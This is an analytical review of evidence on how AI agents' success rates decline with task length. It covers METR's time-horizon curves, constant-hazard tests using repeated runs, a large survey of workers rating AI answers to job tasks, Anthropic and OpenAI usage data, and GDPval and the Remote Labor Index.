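Ord raised this possibility in his 2025 paper, and Zhao worked out when it holds. A mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can exactly reproduce an agent's logistic curve if the 80% horizon on that curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the two Opus models meet this condition. Mixtures in which the risk rises during each task can also reproduce these curves. In Zhao's model, the k of the curve is only a lower limit on the k within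 tasks, so a curve with a k of 0.6 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk within each task. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard rate on tasks of varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53.

### What repeated runs show

Because METR runs each agent several times on every task, its data can show whether failures come from bad luck. If runs are independent, an agent with a 50% chance of success on a task would get the same result in all six runs only 3% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would do so 53% of the time. Many tasks are far shorter or longer than an agent's horizon, so its chance of success on them is close to one or zero and its runs should often agree.

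But Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets were unanimous, well above the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. An agent's chance of success therefore depends heavily on something other than task length. The agent may lack a technique the task requires or misread the instructions the same way each time, or the task itself may be flawed.

Other suites show the same thing, though they don't sort tasks by human time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. About 19.5% of its runs succeeded. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have solved about 82% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 35%.

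In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests AI on aircraft emergency procedures, 31% of the 876 model-task pairs had mixed results over three runs. One model, qwen3.7-max, had a success rate of 59% and passed all three runs on 51% of tasks. If each run had an independent 59% chance of success, it would have passed all three on 20% of tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes using the gap between the observed and expected rates as a routine check on whether repeated runs are independent.

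Chance still affects whether an agent completes a task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using a Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in its scores, and differences between runs for the rest. How much results vary between runs also depends on the model. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of scientific coding tasks, Gemini's result changed between attempts on 33 of 85 tasks and Astra's on only 8.

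Retrying helps when an agent failed by chance, but does little when the agent cannot get past some part of the task.

An agent's success rate can still fall exponentially with task length when its repeated runs at each task all succeed or all fail. Suppose each hour of work has the same chance of containing an obstacle that the agent can never get past. Longer tasks would contain more obstacles, so the share of tasks the agent could do would halve with each additional half-life. All its runs at a given task would have the same outcome, because it would make no random slips. The half-life would then describe how obstacles are spread over tasks.

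### Testing for a constant rate within tasks

Repeated runs make it possible to test for a constant hazard rate even when tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent has a chance p of passing a one-hour task, its chance of passing it twice in two attempts is p². If the hazard rate is constant within each task, its chance of passing a two-hour task with the same hazard rate is also p². The two chances remain equal when averaged over many tasks, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths.

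Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found that agents pass the same task on both of two attempts more often than a constant failure rate predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass an 87-minute task once. With a constant rate, the longer task would be 120 minutes. This corresponds to a k within tasks of about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.4). A k above 1 means that risk rises with length. The estimate was above 1 for all ten of the strongest models in METR's current suite, and the interval excluded a constant rate for nine of them. Ord had concluded in February that risk falls, but no model's interval clearly showed this.

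Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, who used the same data to fit curves for the chance of passing a task on all four of four attempts. The 50% horizon for four passes was about 2.4 times shorter than for a single pass. A constant failure rate within tasks would make it four times shorter.

The result is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, the interval included a constant rate for all ten of those models. Runs that METR launched together might also agree more often because they share a technical problem. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this, but was possible for only five of the ten models, and the interval excluded a constant rate for three of those five.

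Even a k above 1 has several possible explanations. Errors may build up as an agent works. Obstacles in fixed places, as in the example above, would produce the same result even if the agent never got worse. Human time may also understate how much harder long tasks are for AI. Zhao argues that telling these explanations apart requires testing the same task at several lengths, such as a whole project and its first half.

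### Experiments that count steps

Researchers have come closer to testing this with artificial tasks whose length they can vary. They measure length in steps instead of human time, so their results are more relevant to how agents fail than to METR's curve.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The steps were equally hard, and most models got the first one right almost every time, but the chance of an error at each step rose as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that reason at length before answering were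 largely free of this problem, so it may matter less for current agents.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on four kinds of artificial task. A constant failure rate per step, which makes success fall exponentially with task length, fitted better than a sudden threshold or a straight line in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. On a task that required following a chain of links with a tool, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. With sixteen links, a constant failure rate would give at least 76% success, but the model succeeded 13% of the time. An exponential curve can therefore fit better than the two alternatives even when the failure rate is not constant.

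The error rate per step was stable in a task with uniform steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated how often models make a wrong move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The rate hardly changed as the researchers added disks, which makes the solution much longer. Most work is less uniform. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles clustered on a few hard steps.

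### A test across three kinds of work

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents fail at a constant rate, using tasks grouped by how long they take humans. Ten open models attempted 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, three times each. Average success was 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer ones.

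They concluded that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks, from which they predicted 33% on the 30-minute to 2-hour tasks, but they observed 22%. However, their prediction assumes that the longer tasks are only four times as long. Based on the time bands, they are at least six times as long, and usually much longer.

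The conclusion reverses when task length is measured by how long the tasks take humans. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest, which take at least 24 times as long. If it failed at a constant rate per minute, it would succeed on at most 17% of the longest tasks. The fall in the ten models' average success implies a slope no steeper than about −0.8 per tenfold increase in task length, between METR's slopes and the MIT survey's. Most of the human times are estimates, and errors in them may have flattened the slope somewhat.

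How much scores fell with task length depended heavily on the kind of work. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software engineering tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes might need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people equally long. Even if agents failed at a constant rate per action, their failure rate per minute of human work would differ between kinds of work.

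## What did workers find when they judged AI on thousands of job tasks?

Experienced workers judged about 60% of AI answers to written job tasks good enough to use without edits, and task length made little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to 60,845 of these ratings and estimated success at about 63% on tasks that take a person one hour and 57% on tasks that take ten hours.

The study's title contrasts two ways AI could spread through work, as a crashing wave or a rising tide, and the workers' ratings fit the rising tide. In a crashing wave, the success-duration curve is steep, and AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length. In a rising tide, the curve is flat, and success rates improve at all task lengths together. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes Mertens comparing this to standing on a beach, where a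 wave knocks over a few people and a tide rises around everyone.

### Choosing and writing the tasks

Mertens and colleagues started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET. They had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model would save an average worker on each task without lowering quality, and kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. Eloundou and colleagues, who classified job tasks in a similar way in 2024, required a saving of 50%. The 10% threshold excludes work such as surgery or hands-on repairs, but it keeps many tasks in which text is only one part of the work.

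An O\*NET task is a one-line description, such as assigning duties to workers and scheduling their shifts. The researchers used GPT-5 to write six concrete, testable versions of each task, called instances. Each instance describes a single situation in about 150 words or fewer, at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker. A good answer should fit on three pages.

GPT-5 then checked that a text answer could complete the instance, that the instance contained all the necessary information, and that it covered a meaningful part of the original task. In an example from the instructions for the third check, writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers less than 10% of a home health aide's task of helping them eat, because the job is physical care. Writing a software manual covers over 90% of a technical writer's task of producing such manuals. GPT-5 could rewrite a failed instance up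 to ten times. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that still lacked enough valid instances, which left 11,536.

The table gives four instances with the lengths that workers reported for them.

| Reported length | O\*NET task | What the AI had to write |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Prepare itemised restaurant bills | Three bills for a party of five, with a happy-hour discount, two tax rates and a gift card |
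| 30 minutes | Help students outside class | A plan for a video session with a student who is revising a literary essay |
| 4 hours | Create project status presentations | 10 to 12 slides for executives and engineers on a software project running three weeks late |
| 1 week | Devise programmes to develop future executives | The design of a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees |

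A text model can't tutor a student over video, so in the 30-minute instance it plans the session instead. In many instances that involve other people, the model likewise plans the work rather than doing it.

### Collecting the ratings

The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, ranging from small open models such as Llama 2 7B to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every model received the same prompt, ran on its default settings and wrote at most 700 words. METR's agents, by contrast, can run code, see the results and correct their work over many steps.

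Mertens and colleagues recruited workers living in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each worker had at least six months' experience in the occupation they were judging. They chose a task from a list for that occupation and read one instance of it. If they found the instance unclear, unrealistic or unrepresentative, the survey replaced it. They then rated answers from five models, without being told that AI had written them.

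Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view it:

- Ratings of 1 to 3 mean that the answer is not useful and needs substantial or complete rework.
- Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that it is useful after edits.
- A 7 means that it is usable as it stands and minimally sufficient.
- An 8 means that it is usable as it stands and as good as an average worker's output.
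- A 9 means that it is usable as it stands and better than an average worker's output.

The main analysis counts an answer as a success if it scored 7 or more.

The workers also reported how long each task would take a person, nearly always after reading the answers. The median length was 2.75 hours. A tenth of the ratings were for tasks of half an hour or less, and another tenth were for tasks of 25 hours or more. A few very long tasks raised the mean to 10.6 hours.

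The researchers removed people who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly identical ratings throughout, reported implausible times or rushed through the pages. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. The first wave of the survey ran from September 2025 into July 2026 and covers 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks. Those tasks make up 58% of the tasks the researchers plan to include and about 35% of all tasks in O\*NET.

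### Success at three standards of quality

Workers judged 60% of the answers at least minimally sufficient, half at least as good as an average worker's output, and about a quarter better than that output.

| Standard | Ratings counted | Share of answers | Slope per tenfold increase | Success at 1 hour | Success at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7, 8 or 9 | 60.0% | −0.27 | 63% | 57% |
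| Average worker | 8 or 9 | 49.7% | −0.26 | 53% | 46% |
| Better than average | 9 | 27.0% | −0.21 | 29% | 25% |

The last two columns follow from the equations that Mertens and colleagues published for each standard.

Most accepted answers scored above the passing mark of 7. About 10% of all answers scored exactly 7, while 23% scored 8 and 27% scored 9. So workers rated nearly half of the answers they would use unedited as better than an average colleague's.

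The rejected answers had ordinary faults. In the restaurant example, calamari cost $12, happy hour halved the price, and two of the bills split the dish. Each half should have cost $3, but a weak answer charged $6, which raised one bill from $59.84 to $63.08. Another instance required a weekend rota for a 150-room hotel, with a limit of 760 working hours. The weak answer stated that its rota met the limit without adding up the hours, while a good answer listed every shift and gave a total of 514 hours. A third instance required a training session on a new login system, and the weak answer mostly turned the requirements into headings with little under them.

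Success fell steadily with task length, by about 6.6 percentage points per tenfold increase. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the tasks into ten bands by length, length accounted for 91% of the variation in average success between the bands. But the fall is small compared with the differences among answers to tasks of the same length. A model that predicted individual ratings from length alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.005, where 0 means the model predicts no better than the overall average. Values are usually low for yes-or-no outcomes, but this one is close to the minimum. Knowing only that a task takes ten hours instead of one therefore helps very little in predicting whether a particular answer will pass.

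Because the curve is so flat, the time horizon depends heavily on the standard of success. The pooled models have a 50% success rate on tasks of about 100 hours if an answer only has to be minimally sufficient. If it has to match an average worker's output, the 50% horizon falls to about 2.6 hours, although success at any given length drops by only about ten percentage points. At the highest standard, the models have no 50% horizon because the fitted curve is below 50% even for one-minute tasks.

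The 60% figure also doesn't mean that AI could take over 60% of these tasks. Mertens warned against that reading in his interview with Murray. The instances included all the information the models needed, but in a real workplace that information may be incomplete, hard to assemble or restricted by regulation.

### One hour and ten hours

The pooled curve for minimally sufficient answers is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

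The equation matches the data only if time is in minutes. At the median task length of 2.75 hours, it then gives 60% success, the same as the survey's average. With time in hours, it would give 71%.

Mertens and colleagues don't compare this curve with a half-life, but their equation allows the comparison. For a one-hour task, log₁₀(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 1.02 − 0.48 = 0.54, which gives a success rate of 63%. For a ten-hour task, log₁₀(600) is 2.78, so the log-odds are 0.27 and the success rate is 57%.

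Under Ord's constant failure rate, 63% success on one-hour tasks would mean a half-life of about an hour and a half and about 1% success (0.63¹⁰) on ten-hour tasks. Starting instead from 57% success on ten-hour tasks, a constant rate would mean 94% on one-hour tasks, which is an equally poor match.

The table compares three curves that all pass through 63% at one hour. The middle curve's slope of −2 is within the range of METR's published horizons.

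| | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey (slope −0.27) | 68% | 63% | 59% | 57% |
| Slope typical of METR's tasks (−2) | 89% | 63% | 34% | 19% |
| Constant failure rate | 93% | 63% | 16% | 1% |

METR's tasks and the constant rate give different results for ten-hour tasks, but in both, the risk of failure comes mostly from the length of the work. In the survey, most of the failure rate is already present on short tasks. On the survey curve, models fail 30% of five-minute tasks, which leave little time for errors to build up.

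The Weibull exponent k is about 0.09 for the survey, compared with about 0.6 for AI on METR's tasks and 1 for a constant failure rate. The total risk a task carries is the negative natural logarithm of its success rate, which in the survey is 0.46 at one hour and 0.57 at ten. Making a task ten times longer therefore multiplies the total risk by 1.24, where a constant failure rate would multiply it by 10. The exponent k is the base-10 logarithm of this 1.24 ratio.

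Mertens and colleagues also fitted a Weibull-type curve and found a similarly weak effect of task length. This may be partly because the survey combines hundreds of occupations and models of very different ability, and mixing easy and hard tasks lowers k.

### Differences between kinds of work

O\*NET sorts occupations into 22 job families, such as management, healthcare support and legal work. AI's average success rate ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only the written side of those jobs, not physical work such as repairing a boiler.

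In 11 of the 22 families, Mertens and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in success as tasks got longer. The slopes in these families ranged from −0.14 to −0.39, which means that a tenfold increase in task length would lower a 60% success rate by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points. The steepest of these slopes is less than a third as steep as the shallowest slope implied by METR's published horizons, which is about −1.35 for Claude Opus 4.5.

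The other 11 families showed no clear slope. Length may not matter for that work, or the researchers may have had too few ratings to measure its effect. For example, the version of the study that Mertens and colleagues released in April 2026, which used fewer ratings, had 250 ratings of legal tasks and a slope of −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to +0.59. That interval includes both a rise with length and a fall steeper than any clear slope in the July results.

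The April version also gave a slope for computer and mathematical occupations, the family closest to METR's software tasks. It was −0.25, with an interval from about −0.43 to −0.07, based on 1,955 ratings. This is close to the survey's average, so the field of work alone doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. The tasks still differ, because models in the survey had to write one short answer that a person would accept, while METR's agents have to produce software that works.

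### Larger and newer models

Mertens and colleagues compared 20 models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) to 21 smaller ones. The sizes of some commercial models are estimates. They also compared models released in 2025 to those released in 2023 and 2024. The success rates below follow from their fitted coefficients.

| Models | Slope per tenfold increase | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours |
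|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 billion parameters | −0.23 | 63% | 59% | 53% |
| Over 100 billion parameters | −0.32 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| Released 2023–2024 | −0.28 | 63% | 58% | 51% |
| Released 2025 | −0.27 | 71% | 66% | 60% |

The larger models did better at every length, but their lead shrank from about ten percentage points on ten-minute tasks to seven on ten-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may be harder to improve on because a model has to learn to combine many shorter pieces of work. They also suggest that the shrinking lead might reflect differences in when small and large models came out, but the lead still shrank with task length when they accounted for size and release date together.

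Newer models succeeded more often than older ones, by eight or nine percentage points at all three task lengths. On the log-odds scale, the curve moved up and its slope hardly changed. The estimated difference in slope was 0.006, with a standard error four times as large.

A separate analysis of the leading models in each quarter found the same pattern. Their success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Each additional year of release date multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5 (a log-odds increase of 0.41). Mertens and colleagues found no clear sign that the slope of success against task length also changed with release date. They extrapolate the trend to success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length.

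In METR's data, the slope also stays roughly constant as models improve. But the same increase in log-odds at every task length changes success rates differently depending on how steep the curve is. On a steep curve, success rises most on tasks near the model's current limit, because the model already passes nearly all the short tasks and still fails nearly all the long ones. On the survey's curve, success was between roughly 50% and 70% at almost every length, so tasks of every length gained by similar amounts.

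### What changed between April and July

The April version used 17,205 ratings of just over 3,000 tasks. Its main slope was −0.31, equivalent to a loss of 7.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in task length at 60% success. In the July version, the slope was −0.27 and the loss was 6.6 points. The average success rate was the same in both versions.

The order in which workers saw the answers may account for part of the change. The survey showed the five answers in a fixed order until 4 February 2026 and shuffled them afterwards. The slope is −0.36 in the 12,640 fixed-order ratings and −0.24 in the shuffled ones. Fixed-order ratings make up about a fifth of the July data but probably made up most of the April data, which would have made the earlier curve steeper.

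The slopes for individual job families changed more. In April, only about a quarter were distinguishable from zero, and those ranged from −0.25 to −0.93. The steepest, for personal care and service, was based on 485 ratings. In July, about half were distinguishable from zero, and none of those was steeper than −0.39. Both changes are to be expected with three and a half times as many ratings, because small samples tend to produce extreme estimates and hide modest effects. The April slopes for single families, including computing, are therefore uncertain.

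The largest change was in the leading models' 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. In April, Mertens and colleagues estimated this horizon at three to four hours for the leading models of the second quarter of 2024. The coefficients in the July version imply about 30 hours. The estimated success rate on a task of an hour and a half rose by only about seven percentage points between the two versions, from roughly 53% to 60%. Success falls so slowly with task length that this modest revision made the horizon eight or nine times longer.

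## What do records of AI use and tests on paid projects show?

In real use, AI also succeeds less often on longer tasks, but how steeply success falls depends on how much help the AI gets. When OpenAI's agents do research tasks unaided, their success rate falls about as steeply as on METR's software tasks. When people work with Anthropic's Claude in conversation, it falls much more gently, perhaps as gently as in the MIT survey. Tests on whole paid projects give a single success rate for projects of all lengths, so they don't show how steeply success falls with length.

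### How Anthropic estimates length and success

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) studied how people and businesses used Claude from 13 to 20 November 2025. They drew a random sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat service for individuals, and another million records from the API, through which companies' software sends requests to Claude. Most of this use involved Claude Sonnet 4.5.

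To protect privacy, an AI model, Sonnet 4.5, read the transcripts. For each one, it answered questions that included how long a competent professional would need to do the task without AI and whether Claude had completed it. The model was therefore mostly judging its own work, and may well have overlooked mistakes it had already missed while doing the task. A transcript also rarely shows whether the work proved good enough once somebody used it.

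Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with those of a human researcher on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts that users had submitted as feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial examples. Claude's ratings of success agreed with human ratings better when it was asked a simple question than when it was asked a detailed one. In earlier work at Anthropic, Claude's time estimates correlated with the time people spent on software engineering tasks. The researchers are confident that their measures are directionally right, but warn against treating any of them as exact.

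Claude also matched each transcript to a task in O\*NET. Appel and colleagues then averaged length and success within each O\*NET task that had at least 100 conversations, and fitted a straight line through the averages. The line shows whether kinds of work that usually take longer have lower success rates. METR instead relates success to the length of each individual task. An O\*NET task such as debugging can mean fixing one small error or reworking a whole program, and averaging hides that difference.

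### Different results on two platforms

The two platforms gave very different results.

| | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| What one record contains | One request and one reply | A whole conversation |
| Share of use that is for work | 74% | 46% |
| Average estimated task length | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Average success rate | 49% | 67% |
| Length at which the line crosses 50% | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |

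On METR's suite, the 50% horizon of Sonnet 4.5 was about 2 hours.

On the API, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. These rates imply that the log-odds of success fall by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for each tenfold increase in task length. The log-odds differ by 0.61 between the two groups, and the task lengths differ by at least a factor of five. A factor of exactly five gives a slope of −0.87. If typical lengths were 30 minutes and 7 hours, the factor would be 14 and the slope −0.53. The API curve is two to three times as steep as the MIT survey's, but clearly shallower than METR's.

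The API line crosses 50% success at 3.5 hours, yet the average API record has a success rate of only 49% at about half that length. The line runs through averages for O\*NET tasks, while the 49% is an average over records, which gives more weight to a few very common tasks. Fixing software errors alone made up a tenth of API use, and software requests tend to have low success rates.

The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If success falls in a straight line from the average conversation, at 3.1 hours and 67%, to 50% at 19 hours, it loses about one percentage point per hour. On that line, success would drop from 69% at one hour to 65% at five hours, a slope of about −0.27 in log-odds per tenfold increase in task length, the same as in the MIT survey. If that slope continued beyond five hours, success would not reach 50% until about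 1,000 hours. The Claude.ai data are good evidence that success falls slowly over a few hours, but very weak evidence about tasks that take days.

Success rates can differ as much between kinds of work as between short and long tasks. On Claude.ai, requests to develop or repair software averaged 3.3 hours and succeeded 61% of the time, while requests for help with everyday personal matters averaged 1.8 hours and succeeded 78% of the time. The Claude.ai line does not fall 17 points below its average, the same as the gap between these two kinds of request, until tasks reach 19 hours. Length was therefore probably not the main reason that software requests failed more often.

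The Economic Index measures how steeply success rates fall with task length, but only across the kinds of work that users chose to bring to Claude. On Claude.ai, it also counts successes that users helped to produce.

### Help during the task

On Claude.ai, a user can divide a long job into steps, check each result and ask for corrections. Anthropic (2026) gives this as one reason why success fell to 50% at a much longer task length there than on METR's suite. Each API record contains a single exchange, because requests aren't linked to earlier ones. Some of these exchanges come from the middle of longer sessions, so a reply can count as a failure even if a later exchange corrected it.

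When users check an AI's work, its success rate can fall more slowly as jobs get longer. Suppose a job consists of one-hour pieces, and the AI gets each piece right 80% of the time. Working alone, it completes 41% of four-hour jobs and 17% of eight-hour jobs. Now suppose the user checks every piece and the AI gets a second try at any it got wrong. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, 96% of pieces end up right, and the AI completes 85% of four-hour jobs and 72% of eight-hour jobs. Doubling the length now lowers the success rate by 13 points instead of 24.

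The example favors the AI in one respect, because agents that fail a task often fail it again in the same way. But besides asking for another attempt, a user can supply a missing fact, point out the error or do the difficult part themselves.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that researchers had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Counting only the successes without help would cut the success rate in that band by more than half. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so excluding the helped successes should make success rates fall more steeply with task length.

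The steeper curve is the better guide to what an AI can do unsupervised. People who check the work as it goes along will get results closer to the flatter curve, but they will spend more of their own time. By Claude's estimates, users spent an average of 15 minutes on a Claude.ai task that would have taken 3.1 hours without AI.

### Which tasks people choose

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users choose which tasks to bring to an AI. Appel and colleagues point out that these choices reflect what users expect to work, how much effort it takes to explain the task, and how much time they would save. If users avoid tasks they expect the AI to fail, the recorded success rate will be higher than the rate on all the tasks they could have brought.

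This kind of selection can also flatten the curve. Suppose an AI succeeds on 90% of all ten-minute tasks. Half of ten-hour tasks suit it, and it succeeds on 80% of those, but on only 10% of the rest. If users brought it every task, its success rate would fall from 90% to 45%. If they could tell which long tasks were suitable and brought only those, the rate would fall only to 80%. Users have more reason to be selective with long tasks, which usually take more effort to set up and check.

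The tasks people choose also change as models improve. Appel and colleagues warn that a more capable model might not raise the success rates in their records, because users may respond by bringing it harder versions of the same tasks. There is evidence of a shift towards longer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. That figure describes what people ask for, so it doesn't show how often Codex succeeds or how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

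### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of coding agents come closest to showing how the success rate of unaided AI changes with task length outside a benchmark. For its September report, the company used an AI agent to classify each task's outcome and grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In November, it published new estimates using an updated method that counts a task as a success only if the agent completed it without human intervention.

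The slopes and horizons in the table are calculated from OpenAI's success rates, assuming the typical task in the second band is twice as long as in the first.

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Implied slope per tenfold increase | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | −2.3 | 50 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | −1.5 | 2 hours 10 minutes |

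Both slopes are within the range that METR's published horizons imply, and at least five times as steep as the MIT survey's. Two neighbouring bands are too few to estimate a slope precisely, and rounding in the October rates alone could put the October slope anywhere from −1.4 to −1.7. But the fall is steep whatever the exact task lengths. Even if every task in the first band took two hours and every task in the second took eight, the October slope would be −0.76, nearly three times as steep as the survey's.

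Researchers wanted these tasks done, and no one had cleaned them up for a benchmark. The steep fall in success on METR's suite is therefore unlikely to come only from artificial tasks and automatic scoring. It may still be specific to programming, which makes up much of AI research, although in the MIT survey, success on short written answers in computing jobs fell only gradually with task length.

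Agents' success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If researchers learned which long tasks agents could handle, success on long tasks would rise even without better models.

Success rates varied more by kind of task than from one length band to the next. OpenAI reported that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, 35% of those that involved launching training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds OpenAI's rates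 of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

The log-odds of success differ by 2.4 between monitoring runs and writing the code that serves models. At the October slope, a task would have to become about 40 times longer to lower the log-odds by that much. The success rates by task type don't control for length, nor do the rates by length control for type. If longer tasks include more coding and fewer questions, part of the fall with length comes from differences between kinds of work.

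TechRadar notes that work that agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. An AI classifier could count some of that work as successful.

### Short horizons at high reliability

Horizons at 80% success are much shorter in these records than on METR's suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam used the company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart for a single period. He first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Extending the table's unadjusted October curve to 80% success also gives about 16 minutes, though this is a long extrapolation from two bands.

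Naam compared these horizons with estimates that extend METR's results to newer models using Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Those estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing.

Some of the gap comes from differences in how the two sides measure task length. METR's lengths are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume someone who knows the code well, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take two hours or more by METR's standard. The gap would still be at least threefold. This conversion would change the horizon but not the slope, as long as experts are faster by the same factor at every task length.

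### GDPval

In tests on whole deliverables, users neither pick the tasks nor help during the work. Every model gets the same assignments and must produce a finished product.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The model receives the instructions and any reference files, and produces work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare its work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's work as good as the expert's or better.

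The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

This score measures the overall level of success, but not how success changes with task length, because it combines tasks of all lengths. It also uses a different standard from METR's pass mark. An AI can match an expert whose own work is flawed, and it can lose to an expert even when a client would have accepted the AI's work.

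### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The index leaves out projects that require contact with the client along the way, so agents get no corrections.

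The projects are long by the standards of AI tests. The freelancers needed a median of 11.5 hours and an average of about 29 hours, and the median price was $200. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

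These rates also combine short and long projects, and cheap and expensive ones, so they can't be converted into a time horizon without assuming a slope. If, for simplicity, every project is treated as taking the median 11.5 hours, a success rate of 41.3% would put the 50% horizon at nearly 8 hours with a slope of −2, which is typical of METR's suite. With the MIT survey's slope of −0.27, the horizon would be 34 minutes. The flatter curve gives a shorter horizon because tasks must be much shorter to raise the success rate from 41.3% to 50%.

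Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. In autumn 2025, the best models scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects took about four times as long on average. At the steepest slope that METR's horizons imply, −2.3, making tasks four times longer would lower 47.6% to about 18%. Other differences between the tests must account for the rest of the gap. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve video, three-dimensional models or interactive software, while most GDPval tasks call for documents, and the two tests judge quality differently. Plotting them as two points on one success-duration curve would therefore greatly overstate the effect of length.

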